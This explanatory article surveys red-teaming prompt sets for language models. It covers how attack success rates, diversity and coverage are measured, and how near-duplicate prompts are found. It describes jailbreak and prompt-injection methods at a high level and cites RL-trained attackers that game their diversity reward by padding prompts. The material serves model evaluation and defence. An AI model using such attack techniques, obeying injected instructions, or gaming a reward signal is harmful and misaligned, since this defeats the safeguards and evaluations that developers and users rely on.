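# How diverse are red-teaming prompts written by language models, and what do they miss?

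## What is a red-teaming prompt set, and what should it cover?

A red-teaming prompt set is a collection of messages that testers send to a language model to try to make it misbehave, so that they can find its weaknesses. The term "red teaming" comes from security exercises in which one team plays the attacker. Developers use these sets before a release to estimate how often a model will insult its user, leak private data or help with a crime. They also use the prompts that made the model misbehave to train the next version.

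People wrote the early sets by hand, which is slow and costly. Language models now write many of the sets and can produce hundreds of thousands of prompts in one run. A set that large can still contain far fewer distinct tests than prompts, because many of the prompts may make the same request in the same way.

### How a test runs

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set out a three-stage procedure that later work has largely kept. An attacker model writes the prompts, the target model (the one under test) replies to each, and a judge, either a classifier or another language model, marks the replies that count as failures. In their main experiment, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher was both attacker and target, and the judge was a smaller Gopher that the team had trained to spot offensive language. The target gave offensive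 replies to 3.7% of half a million questions, a total of 18,444 failures.

That percentage is the attack success rate: the share of prompts that draw a failure from the target, according to the judge. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for N prompts aimed at one harmful behaviour as

ASR = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

where cᵢ is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in the reply to prompt i, and 0 if not. The rate also depends on details that have nothing to do with the prompts. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of reply they allowed the target could change it by up to 30% under the word-matching judges of earlier work. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, add that a rate from one session may not come out the same in the next. A weak judge can also hide failures altogether. If it does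 not recognise some kind of harm, testers may miss that kind entirely, as Perez and colleagues warn, however many prompts provoked it.

Testers have several ways of getting the prompts:

- People write them, usually while talking to the target and trying to provoke it.
- An attacker model writes them from a short instruction, with no examples. Perez and colleagues gave theirs only the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and collected what it wrote next.
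- An attacker model imitates examples. It sees a handful of existing prompts, often ones that have already worked, and writes more like them.
- A program or a model alters seed prompts, which are existing prompts that serve as raw material. The result may stay close to the seed or drift well away from it, and *AutoRed*, a generation method from 2025, *AutoRed* (2025), reports the distance from the seeds separately from the distance between the new prompts.
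- Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model by reward. The model writes a prompt, earns a reward if the judge marks a failure, and becomes more likely to write that sort of prompt again, which tends to narrow its output.

The targets have changed more than the procedure, and many are now agents, models that read email, browse the web and run code for a user. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), for instance, uses the language model DeepSeek-V4-pro to generate attacks on the agent software OpenClaw.

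### Three ways for prompts to differ

Suppose a library runs a chatbot that must not give away the endings of novels. A tester asks it who the murderer is in a certain detective story.

The tester can add semantic diversity by changing what the prompt asks for. One prompt might ask whether the couple marries at the end of a romance, and another might ask for the last line of a ghost story. These questions are still short and plain and test the same rule, but they mean different things.

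Stylistic diversity is variety in wording, length, register and tactic. The tester can keep asking about the murderer but ask in different ways. One version can be written as if by a tired student with an essay due in the morning, another can be a formal letter, and a third can spread the question over several messages that begin with harmless talk about the suspects.

Harm-type diversity is variety in the categories of harm that the prompts test. The tester adds some by switching from questions about novels to asking which books a neighbour has borrowed, which tests a rule about privacy. Moving to a new type of harm nearly always changes the meaning of the prompt as well. However, prompts can differ in meaning and still test the same type of harm. For example, a set could ask about a thousand novels without ever asking about a loan record.

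Researchers at OpenAI treated variety of goals and variety of style separately. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out that instructions for hijacking a car and guidance on laundering money are both criminal advice, but a model that refuses one may not refuse the other. So they first generated a wide range of goals, then trained an attacker model to pursue them. The attacker's prompts looked diverse by traditional measures, but when the team read them, they found that the attacker often relied on a small set of tactics, so they added a separate reward for variety of style.

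Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Atlas*, use a different division, listing domains, tasks, attack goals and attack methods. They argue that practitioners need all four. They also stress that what counts as harm depends on the application. For example, a shop's chatbot needs tests for toxic input that a tool for summarising internal documents probably doesn't need.

### Diversity is not coverage

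Diversity depends only on the prompts, so it can be measured without running the target model. Coverage is the share of the target's failure modes that the prompts trigger. A failure mode is a kind of misbehaviour with a common cause, and many prompts may trigger the same one. A set that covers one model well may cover its successor badly, because the developer has fixed old weaknesses and introduced new ones.

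Say the library's chatbot has four failure modes. It gives away endings to anyone who mentions an essay, and to anyone who asks in Welsh. It shows loan records to people who claim to be staff. And it obeys instructions that somebody has hidden in a book review, if a user pastes the review into the chat. Here are three sets of 100 prompts, with invented results:

| Prompt set | Attack success rate | Failure modes reached |
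| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about the endings of 100 different novels, in plain English; two happen to mention an essay | 2% | 1 of 4 |
| 100 rewordings of the essay excuse, all about one novel | 95% | 1 of 4 |
| 25 rather clumsy attempts at each of the four weaknesses | 40% | 4 of 4 |

The questions about 100 novels vary in meaning, but they make the chatbot look almost safe. The essay prompts make it fail nearly every time but reveal only one fault. A developer who wanted to repair the chatbot would learn most from the clumsy attempts, even though they have neither the highest success rate nor the most polished writing.

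Real experiments have produced sets much like the essay prompts. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacker with reinforcement learning, its most successful version drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its prompts contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well, so the attacker repeated that question. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a more recent comparison from ASPIRE, a red-teaming system. A search that only exploited what had already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while one that only explored found 81 with a success rate of 40.0%.

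Nobody has a full list of a real target's failure modes, so published coverage figures rely on some stated list instead. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories a run activates. *AutoRedClaw* counts combinations of risk category and attack strategy. Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. They count an entry as covered once one attack of that kind succeeds.

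These figures are not directly comparable. Covering all six broad categories is far easier than covering all 132 sub-techniques, and it can leave many weaknesses within each category untested. Coverage also depends on whether a count includes every attempt or only the successful ones. A set with a prompt in every category covers the list well, but if the target refused every prompt, the set has not yet shown that it can reach any of the target's failure modes.

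### What a narrow set costs

One cost is false reassurance. Damianakis and Psounis give the argument in a simple form. Let R_c be how well a target holds out against a determined attacker who uses only techniques of class c. One working technique is enough for an attacker, so the target is only as robust as its weakest class. If C is the full list of classes and a test tries only some of them, S, then

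min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C

because the lowest value in part of a list cannot be below the lowest value in the whole list. The test overstates robustness unless S happens to include the weakest class. They cite a case where the gap was large. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 60% of scenarios against an attacker that could adapt freely over 150 attempts. It held out in only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one spoofing technique. The freer attacker had evidently not made full use of the technique that worked best.

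Most published success rates are averages, which a narrow prompt set can distort. Near-copies of a prompt that works overstate how often the target fails, and near-copies of one it always refuses understate it. *Intent Laundering* (2026) argues that a group of duplicates in existing safety datasets amounts to a single malicious intent, so one refusal is as informative as refusals of the whole group, and counting each one can inflate a safety score.

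*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) comes from a team at Scale AI, a company that runs red-teaming projects for model developers. The team had experienced testers try to jailbreak four defended models, that is, get past their safeguards. One of the defences, CYGNET, had stopped every automated attack in its original paper, but the human testers succeeded on 70.4% of the harmful behaviours. This gap does not measure human skill against machine skill, because the people could hold long conversations while the automated attacks had a single message. Still, the 0% success rate for one kind of attack was little evidence that the defence would resist another kind.

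Safety training on a narrow set of attacks also protects less well against other kinds. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist GCG, an automated attack that appends strings of characters to a request. GCG's success rate was 5.9% against this model, compared with about 30% against the next most resistant models. The training helped against every attack they tried, but less against those unlike GCG, such as attacks in which a language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose. Narrow training can even make a model more vulnerable to attacks it wasn't trained on. In an experiment that Damianakis and Psounis describe, developers added generated attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's safety training, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. This is a small rise in one experiment, but Anthropic has reported something similar from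 its own work. Early versions of a model that had learned to spot hidden instructions in tool output became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pasted in.

Developers have responded by asking for variety directly. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google now rewards the system that red-teams Gemini 4 for finding new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings, and OpenAI requires its own red-teaming system not to settle into a single style of attack.

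### Four collections and who wrote them

Much of the evidence on diversity comes from a few public collections. According to the original papers, these collections are more mixed than the loose labels "human-written" and "machine-written" often suggest.

A language model wrote most of AdvBench. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, wrote 50 harmful requests and 100 harmful statements themselves. They then showed five examples at a time to Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a model without the usual restrictions, and asked for ten more, until they had 500 of each. Mazeika and colleagues later counted 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench. Rawat and colleagues note that red-teaming studies often use as few as 50 of its entries.

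HarmBench is a list of 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories. GPT-4 summarised the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies, and several researchers on the project used the summary as a guide while designing the behaviours by hand. The list specifies what to ask for, and the tester's attack method determines how to ask. The list can therefore supply semantic and harm-type diversity, but not stylistic diversity.

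The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) collection contains 5,784 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to goad chatbots into unsafe replies. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) first described it, and the published version is *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021). Perez and colleagues took the human questions for their comparison from BAD, and they describe them as 2,598 conversation-starting questions. BAD's test portion has the same number of utterances, counting both speakers across 191 conversations. The "human questions" may therefore include remarks from the middle of a conversation and some lines by chatbots.

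The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks set contains 2,912 prompts from 537 conversations by the Scale AI testers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before those models were released. Li and colleagues kept only the successful attempts and removed many that touched on biological, chemical or computer security. The testers chose their own words and tactics, but their goals came from HarmBench and a set of questions about biosecurity.

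## How is the diversity of a prompt set measured?

Researchers usually summarise the diversity of a prompt set in a single number. They represent each prompt in a form a program can compare, such as a string of words, a point in space or a category label, and then combine the comparisons. Both steps involve choices, and different reasonable choices can change which of two sets scores as more diverse.

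Diversity scores can respond to different kinds of difference. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses Stirling's (2007) distinction between variety, balance and disparity. Variety is how many kinds of thing a collection contains, balance is how evenly the items are spread over those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from each other. Questions about ten novels have more variety than questions about two. If 90 of 100 questions concern the same novel, the balance is poor. Replacing the questions about one novel with requests for a neighbour's loan records increases disparity.

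### Comparing words

The simplest measures compare wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the distinct-n score of a set is

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

A score of 1 means that no run of words appears twice. The score tends to fall as a set grows, because later prompts reuse common phrases.

Self-BLEU starts from BLEU, a translation score that measures how many n-grams one text shares with another. Researchers compute it between the prompts in a set and subtract the average from 1, so that higher means more diverse:

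diversity = 1 − average of BLEU(pᵢ, pⱼ) over pairs of prompts

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that compares single words, where a higher score means that the prompts repeat fewer of each other's words. The paper tests whether an attacker model writes different prompts when it adopts a fictional identity.

Both measures can be misleading even for tiny prompt sets. Suppose a tester asks the library's chatbot "Who is the murderer?" and "Who is the borrower?" The first question tests a rule about spoilers and the second tests a rule about privacy. Four of their six two-word runs are different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. If the tester instead asks "Who is the murderer?" and "Name the culprit now", both prompts make the same request, but distinct-2 rises to its maximum of 1 because no two-word run repeats.

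### Distances between embeddings

To measure differences in meaning more closely, researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the cosine distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

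The most common measure is the average over all pairs. For N prompts with embeddings x₁ to x_N,

mean pairwise distance = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

This average barely rises when new kinds of prompt are added to a set that already has many. Suppose a large set has k equal groups, and the distance between two prompts is 0 if they are in the same group and 1 if they are not. Two random prompts come from the same group with probability 1/k, so the mean distance is about 1 − 1/k. Going from two groups to four raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from 40 to 80 raises it only from 0.975 to about 0.988. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) makes this objection to average dissimilarity in general.

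A different approach uses only each prompt's closest neighbour:

nearest-neighbour distance = (1/N) × Σ min (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)), with the minimum over all j ≠ i

The average distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbor drops quickly when a generator repeats itself. This makes it useful for spotting near-duplicates, which are prompts so similar to another that they test almost nothing new, though someone still has to decide how similar two prompts must be to count. However, the average cannot distinguish mild repetition from total repetition. If a set contains 50 unrelated requests and each appears twice, the average is 0, the same as for 100 copies of one prompt.

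When a generator rewrites seed prompts, testers may also want to know how far it has moved from them. They can average the cosine distance between each prompt and its seed, but every rewrite might have moved in the same direction. Deng and colleagues therefore measure the variety of the changes. For each successful prompt they compute

aᵢ = embedding of the successful prompt − embedding of its seed

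and then average the straight-line distance between all pairs of these differences. In a second version they subtract the embedding of the nearest unsuccessful prompt instead of the seed, to isolate the small change that made an attack work.

The seed version has a flaw. If an attacker turned every seed into the same final prompt, the difference between aᵢ and aⱼ would be just the difference between the two seeds, so a set of identical prompts would score as high as the seeds did. This measure needs to be used alongside one that compares the final prompts directly.

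In the experiments of Deng and colleagues, the diversity ranking depended on the measure. When they gave the attacker the persona of a historical revisionist, the word-based score fell from 0.61 to 0.51, which suggests less diversity. Of the two embedding-based scores, the one based on the nearest unsuccessful prompt rose slightly, from 0.92 to 0.96, and the one based on the seed barely changed. Both changes are small compared with the spread of the distances, so the safest reading is that the persona made the wording more repetitive and had little other effect that these measures can detect.

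### Effective numbers

Friedman and Dieng wanted a score that doubles when the number of kinds doubles. They took the idea from ecology, where researchers report an effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of 10, and the number falls towards 1 as one species takes over.

Ecologists can count species, but prompts don't come sorted into kinds. The Vendi score uses similarities instead. First, the researcher fills an N × N table K with the similarity of every pair of prompts, often the cosine of their embeddings, with 1 for each prompt compared with itself. The next step is to divide the table by N and compute its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_N. These are N numbers, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

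Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If the set is made up of groups of identical prompts, and prompts from different groups have no similarity, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the set. For example, a set with 90 copies of one request and 10 of an unrelated one has nonzero eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and a score of about 1.4. The score ranges from 1, when all the prompts are identical, to N, when no two have any similarity.

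The score depends heavily on the scale of the similarities. Some embedding models may give even unrelated prompts a cosine similarity well above 0, and the score will then be low for any set. Nonsense can also score high, since random strings may have little in common. Friedman and Dieng say that researchers should use the score alongside a measure of quality, which for red-teaming prompts could be the attack success rate.

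There is also more than one Vendi score. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family with an adjustable order q, following the Hill numbers that ecologists use:

Vendi score of order q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The ordinary score is the limit as the order q approaches 1. At order 0, the score is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, however small. As q grows, the largest eigenvalue matters more, and at infinite order the score is 1 divided by that eigenvalue. Low orders therefore suit a tester who cares about rare kinds of prompt.

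Another way to get an effective number is to sort the embeddings into clusters. If s_c is the share of prompts in cluster c, then

cluster entropy H = −Σ s_c ln s_c, and the effective number of clusters is exp(H)

Su and colleagues describe two ways to sort the prompts. One uses k-means, an algorithm that splits points into a chosen number of groups. The other projects the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map and counts the points in each square of a grid. In both cases, the maximum score depends on how many clusters or squares the analyst chooses. The distance between clusters doesn't affect the score, so ten clusters of spoiler questions can score as high as ten unrelated types of harm.

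### Two sets that swap places

Two invented sets of 100 prompts show how much the choice of measure can matter. Set A has two clusters of 50, with a distance of 1 between clusters. Set B has ten clusters of 10, with a distance of 0.4 between any two clusters. In both sets, the distance within a cluster is 0, and similarity is one minus distance.

Each set has 4,950 pairs of prompts. In Set A, 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs join prompts from different clusters and have distance 1, so the mean is 2,500 / 4,950, or about 0.51. In Set B, 4,500 pairs join prompts from different clusters and have distance 0.4, so the mean is 1,800 / 4,950, or about 0.36.

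For the Vendi score, Set A has two nonzero eigenvalues of 0.5, which give a score of exactly 2. Set B has one large eigenvalue, 0.1 × (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 0.64, for what all ten clusters have in common, and nine small ones, each 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04, for the differences between them. The entropy of these ten eigenvalues is about 1.44, so Set B's score is exp(1.44), or about 4.2.

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
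| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Vendi score, infinite order | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Effective number of clusters | 2 | 10 |

Set A scores higher on mean distance and on the Vendi score of infinite order, while Set B scores higher on the ordinary Vendi score. The rankings differ because A has more disparity, B has more variety, and the measures weigh the two differently. A tester who wants to try many requests would probably prefer B, as long as the ten clusters are different requests and not just differences in wording that the embedding model picked up.

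### Separating style from goal

An ordinary embedding mixes a prompt's goal with its style. Beutel and colleagues wanted to reward their attacker for variety of style alone, so they removed the part of each embedding that the goals could explain and compared what was left.

They start with the example attacks that state the goals in a training batch. Let G be a matrix with the embeddings of these examples as its columns. A standard procedure, QR decomposition, finds a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular arrows of length 1 that span the same space as the columns of G. This is the goal subspace. The matrix that projects any embedding onto it is

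P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ

Because the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and P simplifies to QQᵀ. If φ(p) is the embedding of prompt p, then φ(p)P is the closest match to it that any combination of the goal embeddings can produce. Subtracting that match leaves

φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P

which is at right angles to every goal embedding in the batch. During training, the attacker makes several attempts at each goal, and its reward for attempt T depends on the most similar earlier attempt:

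style reward = 1 − max over t < T of cos(φ_style(p_t), φ_style(p_T))

This is a nearest-neighbour distance in which only earlier attempts count as neighbours.

A toy embedding with four numbers shows the effect. The first two numbers represent the goals, spoilers and loan records, and the last two represent the styles, the tired-student excuse and the formal letter. A tired student's request for a spoiler is (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), and a tired student's request for a loan record is (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0). Their ordinary cosine distance is 0.64. Projection sets the first two numbers to zero, which leaves (0, 0, 0.6, 0) for both, so their style distance is 0. A formal letter asking for the same spoiler is (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6). Its ordinary distance from the student's spoiler request is only 0.36, but its style distance is 1.

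Real embeddings do not separate style from goals this cleanly. The example attacks have a style of their own, and if they all open with the same phrase, the projection removes some of that style along with the goals. Anything the goals do not explain counts as style, including padding and stray topics. If the batch has as many linearly independent goal embeddings as each embedding has dimensions, the projection removes everything.

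Measuring style diversity can show differences that a measure of overall diversity misses. In the prompt-injection experiments of Beutel and colleagues, four ways of generating attacks scored between 0.20 and 0.23 on overall diversity, but between 0.50 and 0.78 on style diversity.

### The share of categories reached

Testers who have a list of harms or tactics can skip embeddings and count how much of the list a set reaches. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* defines this for k categories as

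coverage = (1/k) × Σⱼ 1[max over prompts p of Vⱼ(p) > τⱼ]

Vⱼ(p) is a detector's score for how strongly the target's reply to p shows a failure of type j, and τⱼ is the threshold for that type. The bracket is 1 if at least one prompt passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Damianakis and Psounis apply the same rule to their taxonomy.

Coverage quickly reaches its maximum when the list of categories is short. In the tests behind the formula, the new method found 47 vulnerabilities, the older automated method AdvPrompter found 23, and a collection of fixed templates found 18. All three have full coverage because each found at least one vulnerability in every one of the six categories.

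To see whether an attacker leans on the same few techniques, Damianakis and Psounis add a measure based on overlap. If one successful attack uses the set of techniques S and another uses T, the Jaccard distance between them is

1 − (number of techniques in both S and T) / (number in S or T or both)

The average over pairs is 0 if every success uses the same techniques and 1 if no two successes share any.

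### What distorts the scores

Adding text to prompts is an easy way to inflate a diversity score. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its diversity reward by adding arbitrary text to its prompts, so they added a penalty for length. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar finding from RL-Hammer, another attacker trained with reinforcement learning. Such attackers can inflate embedding distances by changing letter case or adding irrelevant prefixes. These changes do not alter the attack technique, so they should not count toward technique coverage.

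Length also affects coverage because a long prompt can combine several techniques. Successful sweep injections from AutoPI, Damianakis and Psounis's red-teaming system, had a median length of 31 words and about two sub-technique labels each. The rival attackers' injections had median lengths of 70 to 219 words and five or six labels each. In a small sample, attackers that combine more techniques in each injection will seem to cover more.

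The choice of embedding model can change both the score and the ranking. Su and colleagues tested mean pairwise distance on sets of Wikipedia sentences with three models. With MiniLM, a small model, the measure was poor at detecting changes in either variety or balance. With Qwen3, it was reasonable at both. With E5, which is about the same size as Qwen3, it was strong on balance but weak on variety. Embeddings designed to represent style failed to capture differences in meaning. Two papers that report "mean cosine distance" may therefore have measured different things.

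Sample size matters because some scores grow with the number of prompts. A Vendi score cannot exceed N, and a larger sample has more chances to hit a rare category. Mean pairwise distance has no such built-in growth. An attacker with 800 successes will usually look more diverse on the growing measures than one with 100, even if both draw from the same source. (How many types remain unseen is a separate problem, with its own estimators.)

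Finally, measuring coverage can become circular if the same taxonomy guides both the writing and the scoring. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* uses the same six categories to instruct the generator, to set a minimum coverage for the search, and to calculate the final score. A full score therefore partly reflects that the generator followed its instructions. Without the coverage requirement, the system found 44 vulnerabilities instead of 47, but they fell into only two of the six categories. The requirement clearly broadens coverage within the list, but the score doesn't measure coverage of harms outside it. The score also puts rival systems that never aimed at these categories at a disadvantage.

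### How AutoPI checks itself

AutoPI may have the same problem, because it has a model write one attack for each of 132 sub-techniques and its main result is the number of techniques that succeed. Damianakis and Psounis address this problem more carefully than most.

Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful injection by the techniques in its text, rather than by the technique it was meant to use. The calls do not reveal which attacker wrote the text, and a label normally counts if two of the three agree. In AutoPI's sweep, 73% of the successes were labelled with the sub-technique that the generator had asked for. A single labelling call had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87 for sub-techniques, although the reference for that test came from one author's rulings on disagreements between earlier calls. Claude's safety filter blocked some calls, so the main comparison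 leaves out about 10% of the successes of one rival, PIMiner.

They next compare attackers at equal sample size. They draw random subsets of 98 successes from each attacker, because the benchmark's own fixed attack has 98, and average the results over 5,000 draws. They also compute two scores that don't use the taxonomy, mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score. Before embedding an injection, they replace its goal and any names, addresses or account numbers in the text with placeholders. Beutel and colleagues instead remove the goal from the embedding.

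The table gives results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks for agents, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner uses a library of strategies that it mined in advance, Climbing the Hill trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo has a language model repeatedly revise its attacks.

| Attacker | Techniques, all successes | Techniques, 98 successes | Mean distance | Vendi score |
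| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 31 | 22.9 | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 0.45 | 9.7 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 16.5 | 0.32 | 5.9 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one seed | 20 | 14.9 | 0.41 | 8.0 |

AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to two and a half once the samples are equal. The two are practically tied on the embedding measures, which use a model instructed to represent rhetorical strategy rather than topic. With a general-purpose model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, PIMiner scores higher, with a mean distance of 0.53 and a Vendi score of 13.9. AutoPI's full sweep, its seed-rewriting version and Climbing the Hill all have mean distances between 0.48 and 0.50 and Vendi scores between 10.6 and 11.8.

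AutoPI's seed-rewriting version (bottom row) uses the fewest techniques, but its attacks are further apart in embedding space than those of AutoDojo, which uses more techniques. The taxonomy and the embeddings evidently measure different kinds of variety.

AutoPI does better on the scenarios that the benchmark's fixed attack fails to break. With 132 successes each, its full sweep covers 26.0 techniques against PIMiner's 20.8, and it leads on both embedding scores with both models. That is the best evidence that its variety is more than an artefact of its own taxonomy. On IPI Arena, a smaller benchmark where the samples have only eight successes each, PIMiner covers 16.9 techniques and the full sweep 8.8, mainly because PIMiner puts about five techniques into each injection and AutoPI fewer than two. AutoPI still has the higher average Jaccard distance, at 0.90 against 0.75.

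Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust target, each attacker had only four to six successes. That is too few to say much about their diversity, so measures that count only successful attacks will become less informative as targets improve.

### Do the scores match human judgment?

A diversity score is only useful if it tracks differences that people would recognise. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) describes an early test of this. Crowdworkers wrote sets of replies to the same message, always in varied words, but with varied content in some sets and nearly the same content in others. In one of the similar-content sets, all five replies to a question about the start of a film said that nothing much had happened. Word-based scores could not reliably separate the two kinds of set. Embedding-style measures did better, and human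 raters did much better than any automatic score.

In pilot tests, the human raters gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written, and they struggled with sets of more than ten replies. They were also poor at rating form and content separately. People therefore can't reliably rate the diversity of a set of 10,000 attack prompts.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, gave three annotators an easier task, which was to group answers that expressed the same or a very similar hypothesis. The annotators worked through ten batches of 20 short answers to creative questions, such as why the stars might be vanishing one by one. The answers came from people, models, and people who had seen a model's ideas, and the annotators didn't know which. The study used the average number of groups as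 its human measure of diversity.

The embedding scores, mean pairwise dissimilarity and the Vendi score, each had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human counts, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was only 0.39 for the share of distinct two-word runs. That share reflected the most extreme case, in which GPT-5.4 worked alone and its 20 answers formed fewer than two groups on average, compared with 7.5 for people working alone. But it did not rank the other conditions correctly. The batches with the most groups, 8.5 on average, had a slightly lower share of distinct runs than the batches that people wrote alone.

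This is encouraging, but ten batches is a small sample, and the GPT-5.4 batches were so repetitive that almost any sensible measure would rank them last. The result also seems to conflict with the advice of Su and colleagues, who tell researchers not to use mean pairwise distance. They built collections of 10,000 items in which they changed only the variety, the balance or the disparity, and checked whether 21 measures ranked the collections correctly. On Wikipedia text, the average correlation for mean pairwise distance was about half its value on simulated data. The Vendi score averaged 0.77, and the best measure, Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network, averaged 0.88. No measure responded to just one of the three components.

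The number of groups in the test data probably explains much of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues used batches with two to nine groups, a range in which mean pairwise distance still changes noticeably. Su and colleagues went up to 50 categories, where it barely changes. Their warning is more relevant to generated red-teaming sets, which are usually large, although they tested single sentences from an encyclopedia and many attack prompts are much longer. Their own software, *emb-diversity* (2026), offers 22 measures and separate settings for meaning and style, but it still includes mean pairwise distance among its three defaults because so many papers use it.

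How well a diversity measure agrees with human ratings also depends on the task and on how the data is cleaned. *PLDiv* (2026) proposes a measure based on the shape of the cloud of embeddings and tests how well it and three other measures match human ratings. The new measure did consistently well on dialogue replies and short prompt completions, but not on story endings. It matched the ratings better after exact duplicates were removed.

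None of these comparisons used attack prompts. The closest thing to a check on red-teaming data comes from Beutel and colleagues, who read examples of their attackers' prompts. An attacker rewarded for avoiding prompts like its earlier ones had a style-diversity score about four times that of an attacker without such a reward (0.21 versus 0.05), but its prompts still looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

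## How are near-duplicates found, and how common are they?

Researchers usually look for near-duplicates in stages, starting with the test that takes the least computation. They remove identical prompts, then prompts that share most of their wording, then prompts whose embeddings are close together. Some also ask a person or a language model whether two prompts make the same request. The share of duplicates they report depends on how many of these tests they run, how strict each one is, and how they group the matches.

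### Identical text

A program can find exact copies by computing a hash of each prompt, a short code that is the same for identical texts. It then keeps one prompt per code. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, normalises the text first so that it also finds copies with trivial differences such as extra spaces.

Even exact matching can remove a large share of prompts. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged twenty public prompt-injection datasets and found that 48.8% of the 868,374 records were exact copies, without any normalisation. Two sources account for about 95% of those copies. Removing them reduced submissions to a public competition from 131,637 to 47,682 different strings, and the TaskTracker dataset from 321,888 rows to 4,190 instructions.

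Normalising texts before comparing them may reveal few extra duplicates. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) collects malicious "skills" (instruction files for agents). Its 8,414 records contain 7,562 different texts before normalisation and 7,539 after, although the cautious procedure left capitals and punctuation unchanged.

### Overlapping wording

To catch copies with small edits, researchers compare the word or character n-grams in two prompts. They usually measure overlap with the Jaccard similarity J, the number of n-grams that appear in both prompts divided by the number that appear in at least one. J equals one minus the Jaccard distance and, like distinct-n, depends only on wording. With two-word n-grams, "Who is the murderer?" has a J of 0.5 with "Who is the borrower?" but 0 with "Name the culprit now".

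Comparing every pair takes too long for a large set. The half a million questions that Perez and colleagues generated form about 125 billion pairs. MinHash is a shortcut that works as follows:

1. A hash function turns each n-gram in a prompt into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest.
2. Two prompts have the same smallest number with probability J. Every n-gram in either prompt is equally likely to have the lowest number overall, and the two minimums match only if that n-gram is in both prompts.
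3. The program repeats this with, say, 100 hash functions. The share of matching numbers is an estimate of J.
4. It splits the 100 numbers into 20 bands of five and compares only prompts that match on a whole band.

With these settings, two prompts become a candidate pair with probability 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰. This probability is over 99.9% for J = 0.85 and about 5% for J = 0.3. By default, *CuratorKIT* uses three-character runs and a threshold of 0.85, and sets the bands based on the threshold.

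Wording overlap can reveal repetition that exact matching misses. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, contains 200 harm-related queries, no two of which are identical even after normalisation. The audit compared runs of eight characters, with an overlap threshold of 0.80, and found that 38 of the queries were redundant. All 38 came from the same source benchmark, one of four, and the largest group had 12 queries.

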